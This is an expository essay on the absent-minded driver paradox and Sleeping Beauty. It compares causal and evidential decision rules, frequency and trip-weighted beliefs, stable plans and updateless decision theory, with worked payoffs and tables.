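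The same claim would answer Titelbaum's challenge about the coin in Beauty's hand, which relies on a probability for "today is Monday". The post still calls Titelbaum's example excellent, because it shows that double halfers cannot avoid the problem by inventing new rules for updating.

dadadarren also objects to the solution of Aumann and his colleagues. They accept the expected payoff at an intersection as meaningful, but where several rules pass their test, as on a road with three intersections, they choose the one that was best in the bar, even if another has a higher expected payoff at an intersection. Since the best plan always passes the test, dadadarren argues, the calculation on the road has no effect on what the driver does.

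### Adlam's doubts about self-location

The philosopher Emily Adlam raises related doubts in *Against Self-Location* (2024), where she distinguishes superficial from pure uncertainty about one's location. Someone who wakes without an alarm and wonders what time it is has the superficial kind, because she woke only once, however the morning went, and she can use facts about how people sleep to judge which times are likely. Uncertainty is pure when all the possible locations exist within one course of events. For example, someone who wakes as one of several identical duplicates knows that all of them exist. No physical process placed her in one duplicate instead of another, so she can't derive the probabilities from such a process.

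Adlam, in *Questioning Self-Location*, illustrates this with seven duplicates whose hair is dyed in seven colours. Each must bet on her own hair colour before looking in a mirror. If they want to maximise their combined winnings, they should treat the seven colours as equally likely. But if the one with red hair will die too soon to spend any money, the duplicates could reasonably leave out her winnings, and then they should bet as if nobody had red hair. Once they have chosen a goal, the probabilities follow from it and no experiment could correct them. Adlam concludes that, for practical purposes, these probabilities are only a measure of how much the agent cares about each duplicate. She extends this conclusion to different moments in one person's life.

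She also denies that the agent must treat all the possibilities as equally likely, because the probabilities would then depend on how one divides the possibilities up. Dividing the results of a die into "one" and "not one", for example, would give "one" a probability of 1/2. People can check how they divide up a die's results against actual results and the symmetry of the throw, but duplicates involve no throw to examine.

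The driver's uncertainty is partly superficial and partly pure. Adlam leaves such mixed cases aside, except for a footnote saying that her view probably favours double halving for Sleeping Beauty. Her view can still be applied to the driver. His random draws determine whether he passes one intersection or two, so those possibilities keep their probabilities of 1 − p and p. If he passes both, no process determines which visit is "this" one, so he may divide p between them as he likes. Under the best plan, his probability of being at the first intersection could be anything from 1/3 to 1.

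Adlam's conclusion is weaker than dadadarren's. She allows any consistent assignment of pure self-locating probabilities and denies only that reason requires a particular one. *Against Many Worlds* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about probabilities in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, and says the conclusion is likely to apply to self-locating probabilities elsewhere.

Her account of what these probabilities represent also fits the two averages. Counting every decision equally means caring twice as much about a trip with two intersections as about a trip with one. The driver doesn't care more about the longer trip, since each trip gives him one payoff.

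### Simulations and outside observers

Measure, a commenter on dadadarren's post, simulated the driver's problem with p = 4/9. As expected, 9/13 of all decisions took place at the first intersection. The average payoff was 32/27 for decisions there and 8/3 for decisions at the second. Weighting these by the share of decisions at each intersection gives about 1.64, which is the overall average when a trip's payoff is counted once for each decision made on it. The average per trip is about 1.19. dadadarren found the mismatch hard to reconcile with the ordinary rules of probability, under which a weighted sum of the averages in each case should equal the overall average. That rule holds for the average over decisions, and it doesn't imply that this average should match the average over trips.

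The simulation shows that anyone can measure how often the driver is at each intersection. This doesn't settle whether he must adopt that frequency as his probability for the present visit, and Adlam argues that repetition cannot settle it in a pure case. If observers can follow a person from one run to the next, they can identify her by her history, so their uncertainty about her location is no longer pure. If she is identifiable only as "me, now", she has a single location and no series of results to compare with her probability.

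*Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) challenges the idea that these probabilities make sense only to someone inside the situation. It describes an outsider, Prince Probability, who meets Sleeping Beauty while she is awake and lowers his probability for heads to 1/3. If he was equally likely to visit on either day, this is ordinary conditioning, because meeting her awake rules out the case where the coin landed heads and the day is Tuesday.

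The driver could have a similar observer, such as an inspector who tosses a coin to choose one of the two intersections and waits there. If the car arrives, the inspector should give probability 1/(1 + p) to being at the first intersection, which is the frequency value. But suppose the inspector's office always sends him to an intersection that the car visits on that trip, and chooses at random when the car visits both. He should then give the first intersection probability 1 − p/2, the trip-weighted value. In both cases the inspector has a definite probability because he knows how his intersection was chosen. The driver has no such selection process to rely on, so these examples show that "here" can have a probability, but not which probability he should use.

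### Many drivers in place of one

Another commenter, JBlack, describes a situation in which drivers should maximise the average per decision. Many drivers enter a lottery that places each at one visited intersection. Each makes a single decision without knowing which intersection it is, and receives the full payoff of that trip.

Suppose 1,500 drivers are waiting and trips go on until every driver has had a turn. If they all continue with probability 2/3, this takes about 900 trips and each driver receives 1.6 on average. If they continue with probability 0.53, it takes about 982 trips and each receives about 1.67. Each trip pays less, but the same number of drivers take part in more trips. The lone driver cannot gain this way, because making fewer decisions on one trip does not give him another.

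JBlack makes the difference clearer with a road that has 1,000 intersections. Turning off at the first pays $100, turning off at the second pays nothing, and turning off at any later one pays $101. Driving straight through to the end also pays nothing. A lone driver who always turns gets $100. If he turns with probability 0.02 at each intersection, he averages about $99.00, so always turning is better. For the drivers in the lottery, always turning also pays $100 each, but the 2% rule pays an average of about $100.92. Under that rule, most of them are at the third intersection or later, on trips that are almost certain to pay $101. The few trips that end at the second intersection involve only two drivers each.

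In another of JBlack's versions, each intersection has its own person, assigned at random. Each person chooses a probability of continuing if the car reaches their intersection, and everyone receives the payoff even if the car never gets to theirs. With two intersections, every trip now pays exactly two people, so the best common rule is p = 2/3. The person whose intersection the car never reaches has the same effect on the average as the extra stop in *The absent-minded variations*.

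### Which premise the puzzle refutes

dadadarren reasons that if the share of decisions at each intersection were a genuine probability, the driver ought to maximise the expected payoff calculated from it. Since this gives the wrong rule, dadadarren concludes that the share is not a probability. The lottery shows that the mistake lies in the first step. A driver in the lottery has an ordinary probability of being at each intersection, which dadadarren accepts. Yet someone who wanted the highest payoff per trip would still go wrong by maximising the average per driver. As JBlack points out, the quantity is equally unhelpful for that purpose when nobody is uncertain about a "here".

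The absent-minded driver can also keep his probability for where he is and still act well, as he does under one-point control. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003) accepts that his evaluation changes on the road, even though he expected the change of circumstances that causes this. It argues, however, that he only appears to be in danger of abandoning the plan.

The puzzle therefore refutes the assumption that the driver should compare rules by their expected payoff per decision, but not the claim that he can have a probability for where he is. dadadarren's denial of that claim needs independent support. Adlam's arguments provide only part of it, since they leave the driver free to choose among many probabilities. The charge of mixing points of view does identify an error in the calculation that leads to 0.53. That calculation uses an average over decisions to choose a rule, but the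 payoff comes once per trip.

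## Which rules for belief and choice agree with the best plan

The driver who arrives at 0.53 combines frequency beliefs with all-visits control. He would reach the best plan if he combined frequency beliefs with one-point control, or trip-weighted beliefs with all-visits control. These two pairings work in every problem with a single agent that can randomise, whatever it forgets. If such an agent has adopted the best plan and uses either pairing to review its behaviour at an information set, it will find no reason to change.

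### Causal and evidential choice

Tewolde and colleagues define causal and evidential decision theory for an agent that is following a plan and finds itself in an information set. A causal agent has one-point control, so it considers changing its action on this visit only. An evidential agent has all-visits control, so it considers changing its rule for all visits to that information set, including past and future ones. Both agents expect to keep to the plan at every other information set. In the match-nature game, an agent that has seen chance move left does better by going on than by stopping only if it also changes its later choice. It expects to keep to the plan there, so it stops, as the best plan requires.

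For a causal agent, a mixture of actions is worth the average of their values, so the agent only needs to compare single actions. An evidential agent must also compare mixtures. For example, the driver expects a payoff of 1 if he always continues and 0 if he always exits, but he would do better than either by continuing with probability 2/3.

The driver can combine either kind of control with either belief rule. Each combination leads to one value of p that he would not want to change.

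| Control | Beliefs | p | Probability of being at the first intersection | Average payoff per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-point (causal) | Frequency | 2/3 | 0.600 | 1.333 |
| One-point (causal) | Trip-weighted | about 0.743 | 0.629 | 1.316 |
| All-visits (evidential) | Frequency | about 0.528 | 0.655 | 1.275 |
| All-visits (evidential) | Trip-weighted | 2/3 | 0.667 | 1.333 |

The figure of 0.743 comes from comparing the two actions under trip-weighted beliefs, which give the first intersection 1 − p/2 and the second p/2. Exiting is worth 0 at the first and 4 at the second, or 2p overall. Continuing is worth 4 − 3p at the first and 1 at the second, which comes to

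(1 − p/2)(4 − 3p) + p/2 = 4 − 4.5p + 1.5p².

The driver is content with a mixture only if exiting and continuing are worth the same, so that

1.5p² − 6.5p + 4 = 0.

The solutions are (6.5 ± √18.25)/3, or about 0.743 and 3.59, and only 0.743 can be a probability. He would not settle at p = 0, where continuing is better by 4, or at p = 1, where it is worse by 1.

The other two combinations sometimes lead to the best plan too. *The absent-minded variations* added a stop after the first exit, so every trip included exactly two decisions. On that road, both belief rules give 1/2 to the first intersection, p/2 to the second and (1 − p)/2 to the extra stop, and all four combinations lead to p = 2/3. The differences disappear in every problem without absentmindedness, because the agent never has a second visit to control or count. Tewolde and colleagues prove that in such problems the causal test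 with frequency beliefs and the evidential test with trip-weighted beliefs accept the same plans.

### Why one-point control goes with frequency beliefs

Suppose an agent plans to sometimes take action b at information set I, and we move a small probability ε from b to another action a. The change applies at every visit to I. Let P(h) be the chance of reaching a point h in I under the original plan, and let U(h, a) be the expected utility of taking a at h this once and following the original plan afterwards.

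On most trips, the change makes no difference to what the agent does. The chance that it replaces b with a at a particular point h is about εP(h), and the agent then gains U(h, a) − U(h, b) on average. It may also replace b with a at two visits on the same trip, but the chance of that is proportional to ε², which becomes negligible next to ε as ε shrinks. The slope of V in this direction is therefore

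Σ_h P(h) [U(h, a) − U(h, b)].

A causal agent with frequency beliefs adds up the same gains, but weights each by P(h)/F, where F is the expected number of visits to I. Hence

slope of V = F × (the causal agent's expected gain from taking a instead of b).

Since F is positive whenever the agent can find itself in I, the slope and the expected gain have the same sign. If the causal agent preferred a to b, it could raise V by shifting a little probability from b to a, so its plan would not be the best. Every best plan therefore passes the causal test with frequency beliefs.

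For the driver, the gains weighted by P(h) sum to (4 − 3p) − 3p = 4 − 6p, the slope of V(p) found earlier. At p = 1/2, for example, the slope is 1. Continuing is then worth 2 to the causal driver and exiting is worth 4/3, so he gains 2/3 by continuing. Multiplying this gain by his 3/2 expected visits gives 1, the same as the slope.

The full effect of raising p by ε is

V(p + ε) − V(p) = (4 − 6p)ε − 3ε².

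The last term comes from trips on which the increase makes him continue at both intersections when he would otherwise have exited at each. Changing only the first choice would have taken him home, but changing both takes him to the motel, which is worth 3 less.

Trip-weighted beliefs don't fit this calculation because they give the second intersection only p/(2 − p) times the weight of the first, when it should have p times the weight. Under the best plan, the ratio is 1/2 instead of 2/3. The driver gives too little weight to the intersection where continuing is a mistake, so he continues too often.

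Tewolde and colleagues point out that a small shift in a rule is an evidential change, because it applies at every visit. One-point control captures the main effect of that shift. A causal driver may therefore be wrong about how much he controls but still right about which small changes would improve his rule. He can't rely on one-point control for larger changes. At p = 1/2 he correctly finds continuing better than exiting, but if he responded by continuing every time, his average payoff would fall from 5/4 to 1.

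### Why all-visits control goes with trip-weighted beliefs

Now let the agent consider using a new rule α at every visit to I while following the plan everywhere else. With trip-weighted beliefs, it expects

E(α) = Σ_{z via I} P(z | α) u(z) / P(I),

where the sum covers the endings whose paths pass through I, and P(I) is the chance of reaching I at least once.

This chance can't depend on α. Before its first visit to I, the agent has acted only at other information sets, where it follows the plan, so α has not yet had any effect. The endings that avoid I have the same probabilities under every α for the same reason. Let c be what they contribute to the expected payoff. Then

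V(α) = P(I) E(α) + c.

P(I) is positive, and neither P(I) nor c depends on α, so the rule with the highest E(α) also has the highest V(α). Every best plan therefore passes the evidential test with trip-weighted beliefs.

Suppose the driver's car fails to start one night in four, and he then sleeps at the bar, which is worth 2 to him. In advance, his expected payoff is ¾V(p) + ½. At an intersection he knows that the car has started, so he divides ¾V(p) by the ¾ chance of reaching an intersection and expects V(p). Both payoffs are highest at p = 2/3. With frequency beliefs he would instead divide by the expected number of intersections, which depends on p.

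This proof doesn't use slopes, so it also applies to an agent that cannot randomise. For example, the driver without a random device keeps to his plan to continue. The causal proof fails for him because it relies on shifting a small amount of probability. The slope of V at p = 1 is −2, so he would do better to exit occasionally, and his wish to exit at an intersection correctly reflects this. But he cannot exit only occasionally. Piccione and Rubinstein think the paradox is strongest in this version, so the evidential pairing's ability to handle it counts in its favour.

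However, the evidential agent's belief about its location has very little effect on its choice. Trip-weighting divides each trip's probability among the visits on it, but under all-visits control the trip has the same payoff whichever visit the agent is on, so the shares add back up to the trip's probability. In a forum discussion of a similar proof, one commenter called the division a null operation. Caspar Oesterheld, who had written the proof, replied that the division's only purpose was to keep a version of evidential decision theory in which agents have beliefs about their location. The agent could divide a trip's probability in any other way, as Adlam would allow, and choose the same rule, so in effect it is scoring whole plans. A causal agent, by contrast, needs the right probability for each point, so the causal pairing comes closer to showing that an agent can act well on a belief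 about where it is.

The two theorems also don't settle the dispute between halfers and thirders, because each belief rule succeeds with one of the driver's two possible assumptions about control.

### What the tests select

Every best plan passes both tests, but a plan that passes need not be the best. Tewolde and colleagues describe exactly which plans pass each test.

A plan passes the evidential test with trip-weighted beliefs if its rule at each information set is best given its rules at the others. If the agent has only one information set, as the driver does, only a best plan can pass. With several, a plan can pass even when changing two of its rules together would improve it. Tewolde and colleagues compare this to a game in which each information set has its own player and all the players receive the same payoff.

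The plans that pass the causal test with frequency beliefs are the stable plans. Tewolde and colleagues prove that these are exactly the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker points for maximising V. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions are a general test for a maximum when the variables have limits. The slope is zero at a maximum inside the limits, but it may be nonzero at a maximum on the edge, as long as V could rise only by going beyond the limit.

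Here the variables are the probabilities of the actions, which cannot be negative and must add up to 1 at each information set. The slope of V for an action is the rate at which V rises with that action's probability while the other probabilities stay fixed. It is calculated without requiring the probabilities to add up to 1, although those of an actual plan must. A plan satisfies the conditions if, at each information set, V has the same slope for every action the plan uses and no higher slope for any action it leaves out.

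For the driver, let c and e be the probabilities of continuing and exiting, so that V = 4ce + c². The slope of V is 4e + 2c with respect to c and 4c with respect to e. At c = 2/3 and e = 1/3, both slopes equal 8/3, so the best plan satisfies the conditions. Each action is worth 8/5 to the causal driver, and multiplying this by his 5/3 expected visits gives the same 8/3.

That relation holds in general and proves the theorem. The slope for any action at an information set is the expected number of visits to that set multiplied by the action's value to a causal agent with frequency beliefs. The expected number of visits is the same for every action at the set, so ranking the actions by slope gives the same order as the causal agent's ranking. If the plan never reaches an information set, all the slopes there are zero, and the causal test doesn't apply.

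On the map in Deck and Sarangi's experiment that paid 2, 5 and 4 dollars, the expected payoff is 2 + 3p − p², which is highest at the edge, p = 1. The slope, 3 − 2p, is still 1 there, but p can't go any higher, so always continuing satisfies the conditions. A causal driver with that plan and frequency beliefs values continuing at 4 and exiting at 3.5. His gain of 1/2 from continuing, multiplied by the two visits per trip, again equals the slope.

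Every plan that passes the evidential test with trip-weighted beliefs also passes the causal test with frequency beliefs, because if a plan's rule at each information set is the best available given its rules at the others, no small shift in probability there can raise V. Every problem of this kind has a best plan, so at least one plan passes both tests.

### How the results developed

Piccione and Rubinstein proved the causal theorem as Proposition 3 of the 1997 article that introduced the driver. If a behavioural strategy is optimal, then, given frequency beliefs, no self could do better by changing its action at one visit. They prove this by shifting a little probability between two actions and comparing slopes. They present the result as one resolution of the paradox, but say its value depends on whether it is appropriate to assume that the agent's other selves will stick to the plan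 whatever the current self does. They have no firm view about which resolution is right.

Philosophers later connected choices with answers to the Sleeping Beauty problem. *Putting a Value on Beauty* (Briggs, 2010) showed that, for a class of cases, thirding with causal decision theory and halving with evidential decision theory both agree with the choice that is best from the outset.

Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016) proves the causal result in a setting closer to a POMDP. The environment moves between states, and the agent chooses using only its current observation. UDT is updateless decision theory, under which the agent follows the policy that is best from the outset. SIA is the self-indication assumption, which gives frequency beliefs here. The environment can return to the same state many times, so it need not be a tree, and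 the expected number of visits to a single state can exceed 1. The expected number of steps before the end must be finite.

Taylor doesn't divide by the total number of visits, so the weights don't add up to 1. This doesn't change how the agent ranks actions, and the formula stays defined for an observation that never occurs. Taylor hoped that a condition on single actions might sometimes give a faster way to find good policies than comparing whole policies. But the condition is necessary but not sufficient, so an agent that meets it still needs some way to make sure its policy is the best overall.

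The setting also includes prediction problems in which the predictor works by running a copy of the agent. The copy and the original receive the same observation, just as the driver sees the same thing at both intersections.

Oesterheld proved the evidential counterpart in a comment on Taylor's post. He used self-sampling with a reference class containing only the moments when the agent makes its current observation, which gives trip-weighted beliefs. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) then combined the two results in a working paper, *Can de se choice be ex ante reasonable in games of imperfect recall?* According to Tewolde and colleagues, the paper describes both tests in terms of V and shows that every best plan passes the evidential test and every plan that passes the evidential test also passes the causal one. Tewolde and colleagues added the result that the stable plans are exactly the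 Karush-Kuhn-Tucker points.

Other work extends the tests to games with several players. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone, and a game with imperfect recall may not have one. *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) generalises Piccione and Rubinstein's test of one visit at a time and proves that every finite game has a weaker kind of equilibrium based on this test. *Imperfect-Recall Games*, by Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, extends both the causal and the evidential versions of the tests.

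### When a stable plan must be the best

In some problems, the causal test with frequency beliefs accepts only best plans. Conitzer, in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, studies additive games, in which each decision adds its own amount to the total payoff. He shows that a causal thirder always achieves the highest expected payoff, judged from the outset, while a causal halfer sometimes does not. If no decision affects which others the agent will face, V changes at a constant rate as the agent shifts probability from one action to another, so if a small shift raises V, a larger shift in the same direction raises it further.

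*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a version of Newcomb's problem that has this form. An agent may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor has tossed a fair coin to decide how to fill it. On heads, it fills the box with probability 1/2 whatever the agent will do. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulated agent takes the opaque box alone. The prediction is therefore right 75% of the time.

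The agent can't tell whether it is the real agent or the simulation. It decides once if the coin landed heads and twice if it landed tails, as in the Sleeping Beauty problem. A thirder gives probability 1/3 to being the simulation, and a halfer gives it 1/4. In the simulation, taking only the opaque box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in it. In reality it costs $1,000. For a causal thirder, taking only the opaque box is therefore better by

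1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000 ≈ $332,667.

Multiplying by the expected number of decisions, 3/2, gives $499,000. This equals the difference between the values of the two plans judged from the outset, $750,000 and $251,000.

A causal halfer makes the same choice with these amounts, but not if the opaque box can contain only $2,500. Taking that box alone is then worth $1,875 on average, and taking both is worth $1,625. The thirder compares $2,500/3, or about $833, with two thirds of $1,000, or about $667, and correctly takes only the opaque box. The causal halfer compares $625 with $750 and takes both. An evidential halfer avoids this mistake because it expects the simulated agent to choose as it does, so it compares $1,875 with $1,625.

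### Links between different information sets

The evidential theorem assumes that the agent's choice is evidence only about other visits to the same information set. In *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists*, Conitzer (2015) gives an example where the choice is also evidence about what the agent would do with different but symmetric information. An evidential agent then accepts bets that together guarantee a loss, whether it is a halfer or a thirder.

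Changing the driver's road shows where the proof fails. Suppose one intersection has a red sign and the other a blue one, and a fair coin decides which comes first. The driver sees the colour but cannot remember whether he has passed the other sign. He now has two information sets and visits each at most once, so he is no longer absentminded and both belief rules agree.

Red and blue play the same role, so he may take his choice at red as evidence that he would choose the same p at blue. But if the blue sign comes first, he reaches the red one only by continuing at blue. His chance of seeing the red sign at all is therefore (1 + p)/2, which depends on p, whereas the proof requires a chance that does not. Dividing V(p) by this chance gives his expected payoff at the red sign, 2V(p)/(1 + p), so he again wrongly chooses p of about 0.53, even with trip-weighted beliefs.

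An evidential driver who assumes that his choices at the two colours must match also misses a better plan, which is to exit at one colour and continue at the other. This plan gets him home whenever the colour at which he continues comes first, so its expected payoff is 2. In the discussion of Oesterheld's proof, a commenter objected that conditioning on the current observation is at best unnecessary and may prevent an agent from coordinating its choices across different observations. Oesterheld agreed that such coordination is better but saw no good way for an evidential agent to achieve it. He thought that an agent must judge whole policies before it observes anything if its preferences over them are to be consistent, since it may prefer different policies after different observations.

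Cooper and colleagues ask how far the causal pairing can go when the agent's choice is linked to something other than an exact copy. In one of their examples, a prisoner called Dorothea must decide whether to cooperate with her twin, Theodora, who reasons much as she does. Theodora will wake and decide twice, with no memory in between. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she expects Theodora to cooperate on each waking with probability

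1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Theodora isn't a copy of Dorothea, but Dorothea can get the same probabilities by imagining that Theodora simulates her three times on each waking, follows the majority of the simulated decisions with probability 5/6, and does the opposite otherwise. There are then six simulated decisions and one real one, so frequency beliefs give Dorothea a probability of 1/7 that she is the real Dorothea. With that belief, causal choice permits the best plan.

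An exact model of this kind exists only if the link between the two agents' probabilities is a suitable polynomial. Cooper and colleagues develop a more general rule for beliefs that works for any link with a well-defined slope. If the link jumps from one value to another, then in some problems a causal agent would not accept the best plan under any reasonable belief about her location.

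## Stable plans that are not the best, and the case for keeping to the best plan

An agent with one-point control and frequency beliefs will always accept the best plan, but it may also accept a worse one. This does no harm on the driver's original road, because his best plan is his only stable one. Other roads have several stable plans, so the driver needs some way to pick the best.

### Roads with more than one stable plan

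Let the first exit pay 1, the second 0 and the end of the highway 2. The expected payoff is then

V(p) = (1 − p) + 2p²,

which is highest when the driver always continues and collects 2. But suppose he expects to exit at every intersection. He must then be at the first one, where exiting pays 1. If he continued, he would expect to exit at the second and get 0. Under one-point control he therefore exits, for half of what he could have had. He would gain by continuing at both intersections, but he only considers changing what he does at one.

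Continuing with probability 1/4 is also stable. The driver then gives probability 4/5 to being at the first intersection, and exiting and continuing are each worth 4/5. Yet the plan's expected payoff is 7/8, the lowest of any plan on this road. Changing p from 1/4 by ε in either direction raises V by 2ε². One-point control leaves out that gain because it includes only changes proportional to ε.

Aumann and colleagues have a longer example, which dadadarren retells. The road has three intersections that look alike. The exits pay 7, 0 and 22 in that order, and the end of the highway pays 2, so

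V(p) = 7(1 − p) + 22p²(1 − p) + 2p³ = 7 − 7p + 22p² − 20p³.

The slope, −7 + 44p − 60p², is zero at p = 7/30 and p = 1/2, and both are stable. The plan p = 0 is also stable, because the slope there is negative and p cannot go below 0.

| Stable plan | Expected payoff at the start | Expected payoff at an intersection |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0 | 7 | 7 |
| p = 7/30 | about 6.31 | about 6.37 |
| p = 1/2 | 6.5 | 50/7, or about 7.14 |

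The best plan is to take the first exit, but at an intersection, p = 1/2 appears to be worth more. Under p = 1/2, the driver assigns probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 to being at the first, second and third intersections. The rest of the trip is worth 6.5 from the first, 6 from the second and 12 from the third. The average, weighted by those probabilities, is 50/7, and exiting and continuing are each worth the same amount.

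The 50/7 is another average over decisions. In eight typical trips with p = 1/2, four end at the first exit, two at the second, one at the third and one at the end of the highway. Their payoffs total 28 + 0 + 22 + 2 = 52, or 6.5 per trip. The driver makes 14 decisions on these trips. If each decision is credited with the whole payoff of its trip, the 22 and the 2 each count three times and the total is 100, or 50/7 per decision. A driver who exits at once makes one decision per trip, so he averages 7 both per trip and per decision. The higher per-decision average for p = 1/2 is therefore no reason to prefer it, but that alone does not give a driver who expects to follow p = 1/2 a reason to leave it.

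### Where all-visits control helps

With all-visits control and trip-weighted beliefs, the driver's expected payoff at an intersection is V(p). He compares expected payoffs of 2 and 1 on the shorter road, and 7 and 6.5 on the longer one. He chooses the best plan on both roads because he considers changing his rule at all intersections at once.

Frequency beliefs spoil the result on the longer road. There the average per decision is

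(7 − 7p + 66p² − 60p³)/(1 + p + p²),

which is highest at about p = 0.495. (JBlack, commenting on dadadarren's post, puts the maximum at exactly 1/2.) On the shorter road, all-visits control leads to the best plan even with frequency beliefs.

All-visits control does not help when the two choices that need to change belong to different information sets. In Example 3 of Piccione and Rubinstein's original article, an agent chooses left or right, forgets which, and chooses again. Suppose the payoff is 2 for choosing right twice, 1 for choosing left twice, and 0 for a mismatch. If the agent expects to choose left at the second stage, it should choose left at the first, and if it believes it chose left at the first, it should choose left at the second. It visits each information set only once, so one-point and all-visits control are the same, as are the two belief rules. Choosing left twice therefore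 passes both tests, although choosing right twice would double the payoff.

The agent would escape if its first choice also settled the second, since it would then be comparing whole plans. But control over later choices is not always enough. In another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, chance picks one of two branches, which pass through the same two information sets in opposite orders. The agent may stop or go on at each set, and it never knows whether it is facing its first or second decision. Stopping at the first decision is worth 4, stopping at the second is worth 0, and going on twice is worth 3. The best plan is always to stop, which is worth 4. Suppose the agent instead expects always to go on. It then thinks it is equally likely to be at either decision. If it switches to stopping from now on, it expects ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2, which is less than 3. If it goes on here and stops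 at the other set, it expects 1.5. So it keeps to a plan worth 3, because by the time it reviews the plan, it may already have passed the first decision, the only one where stopping is worth 4.

### Choosing among stable plans

Aumann and his colleagues treat the driver at different intersections as different players in a coordination game, each taking the others' behaviour as given. Such a game can have several equilibria, and no player can choose among them alone. As dadadarren explains their view, outside influences such as custom and tradition normally settle which equilibrium people follow. The driver at one intersection cannot confer with himself at another, so he can coordinate only at the planning stage. He chooses p = 0 at that stage and has no reason to depart from it on the road.

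dadadarren finds this ad hoc. Even among separate people, it is quite plausible that each would pick the equilibrium with the highest payoff, and the appeal to absentmindedness does not explain why the driver could not do the same. If he did it with the payoffs he calculates on the road, he would choose p = 1/2.

JBlack agrees that the driver can coordinate on the road, but thinks he would be coordinating on the wrong quantity. This seems right. Aumann and his colleagues assume that the driver will find the same reasoning sound at every intersection. If that reasoning is to choose the stable plan with the highest V(p), he will choose p = 0 at each of them, without having to remember what he decided in the bar. Their answer identifies the right plan, but he can choose it on the road as well as in the bar.

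JBlack also argues that if a driver planned on p = 0 and now finds p = 1/2 attractive, he is assuming, with no evidence, that he abandoned a good plan before he reached the first intersection. dadadarren replies that the driver may have had no plan to abandon, since he can set off without thinking about his exits and work out what to do when he comes to one.

Contributors to the LessWrong forum developed updateless decision theory, which is meant to give the same advice in either case. The agent keeps a description of the whole problem with its initial probabilities, and does not revise them when it observes something. It uses these probabilities to find the policy with the highest expected utility, where a policy is a table that assigns an action, or a random draw among actions, to each possible observation. Then it looks up its present observation in the table and does what the table prescribes.

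For the driver, the table has a single entry, and on any of these roads he fills it with the best p. In Example 3, the table has an entry for each stage. An early version of the theory selected an action for the present observation alone, which could leave the agent guessing about its choice at the other stage. A later version selects the whole table at once, so the agent chooses correctly at both stages. On the road with red and blue signs, the driver does equally well by exiting only at red or only at blue, but he must still follow the same one of these plans at both signs.

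This answers the question of which stable plan to follow by dropping the requirement that a plan be stable. It also drops the principle that an agent should maximise expected utility given its present beliefs, at least when those beliefs are about its location. Anyone who wants to keep that principle will not think the conflict is resolved.

### The Y/N test

The best plan fails Piccione and Rubinstein's test, in which the driver types Y to follow his program or N to replace it with one that continues with probability p* from then on. If his program uses p = 2/3 and he believes that he typed Y at any earlier intersection, typing Y is worth 8/5, while typing N is worth

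3/5 × (4p* − 3p*²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p*) = 8/5 + (6p* − 9p*²)/5.

This is more than 8/5 for any p* between 0 and 2/3.

A driver who would type N now would presumably have typed it earlier too, which weakens the test. But the test has an advantage over one-point control because the new program also covers the intersections ahead. On the road that pays 1, 0 and 2, a driver whose program always exits knows that he is at the first intersection. If the screen offers a program that always continues, he will type N and collect 2.

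On the three-intersection road, the best plan, p = 0, passes the test. Under it, the driver is certain that he is at the first intersection, and no replacement has an expected payoff above 7 from there. The plan p = 1/2 fails, since replacing it with p* = 0.4 appears to raise his expected payoff from 7.14 to 7.28. The plan p ≈ 0.41 also passes, although its expected payoff is only about 6.45 per trip.

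The table shows which values of p the driver would not want to change under each assumption.

| Payoffs, in order | Best plan | This visit only, frequency beliefs | This visit and later ones (Y/N test), frequency beliefs | Every visit, frequency beliefs | Every visit, trip-weighted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 4, 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/9 | about 0.53 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0, 2 | 1 | 0, 1/4, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
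| 7, 0, 22, 2 | 0 | 0, 7/30, 1/2 | 0, about 0.41 | about 0.495 | 0 |

### For and against the best plan

A simple argument favours keeping to the best plan. The driver has the same information at every intersection and uses the same method to decide at each one, so he will continue with the same probability each time. Over many trips, he will do as well as a driver who chose that probability in the bar. No plan has a higher average than the best one, so no method of deciding on the road can improve on it.

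Piccione and Rubinstein accept something close to this. At the end of the article that introduced the paradox, they call commitment to the best plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior". They can hold this and still have no firm view about how to resolve the paradox, because knowing which plan to commit to does not explain what is wrong with the reasoning that leads the driver to abandon it.

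Scoring whole plans also lets the driver choose well when the best plan is unavailable. If he has only a fair coin, tossing it at each intersection is worth 5/4 per trip, which is better than the 1 he gets by driving straight on. He should also be willing to pay up to 1/12 to swap it for a coin that continues two times in three. Schwarz complains that the approach of Aumann and his colleagues provides no such ranking, since it only picks out plans that the driver would not want to change. This is a fair criticism of stability as a guide to choice. But the claim in Schwarz's draft that no plan is stable on a road that pays 1, 4 and 1 is too strong, because exiting and continuing are both worth 2 there when p = 1/2.

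The main objection is that the driver may never have had a chance to plan. Piccione and Rubinstein sort the replies to their article by this question. Battigalli, Halpern, and Aumann and his colleagues all assume a planning stage, while Gilboa does not allow for one. If the driver first considers the problem at an intersection, he never made the best plan, though he would have if he had planned beforehand, and he can ask why it should bind him now. One answer is that V(p) is the average payoff per trip whether or not he ever sat in the bar and planned, so a driver who cares only about how trips end can use it wherever he is.

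That answer needs an agreed starting point. The driver has one, since every trip he decides about begins before the first intersection. In the match-nature game, an agent at the outset plans to stop if chance moves left, but if the analysis begins after that move, the best plan is to go on and choose L. Cooper and colleagues similarly point out that if the predictor in Newcomb's problem based its forecast on the agent's DNA at birth, a causal agent planning at any later time would still plan to take both boxes. The advice to follow the plan that was best beforehand is therefore incomplete until someone specifies when "beforehand" was and how the agent judged plans then. Updateless decision theory is incomplete in the same way until someone specifies which original probabilities to use.

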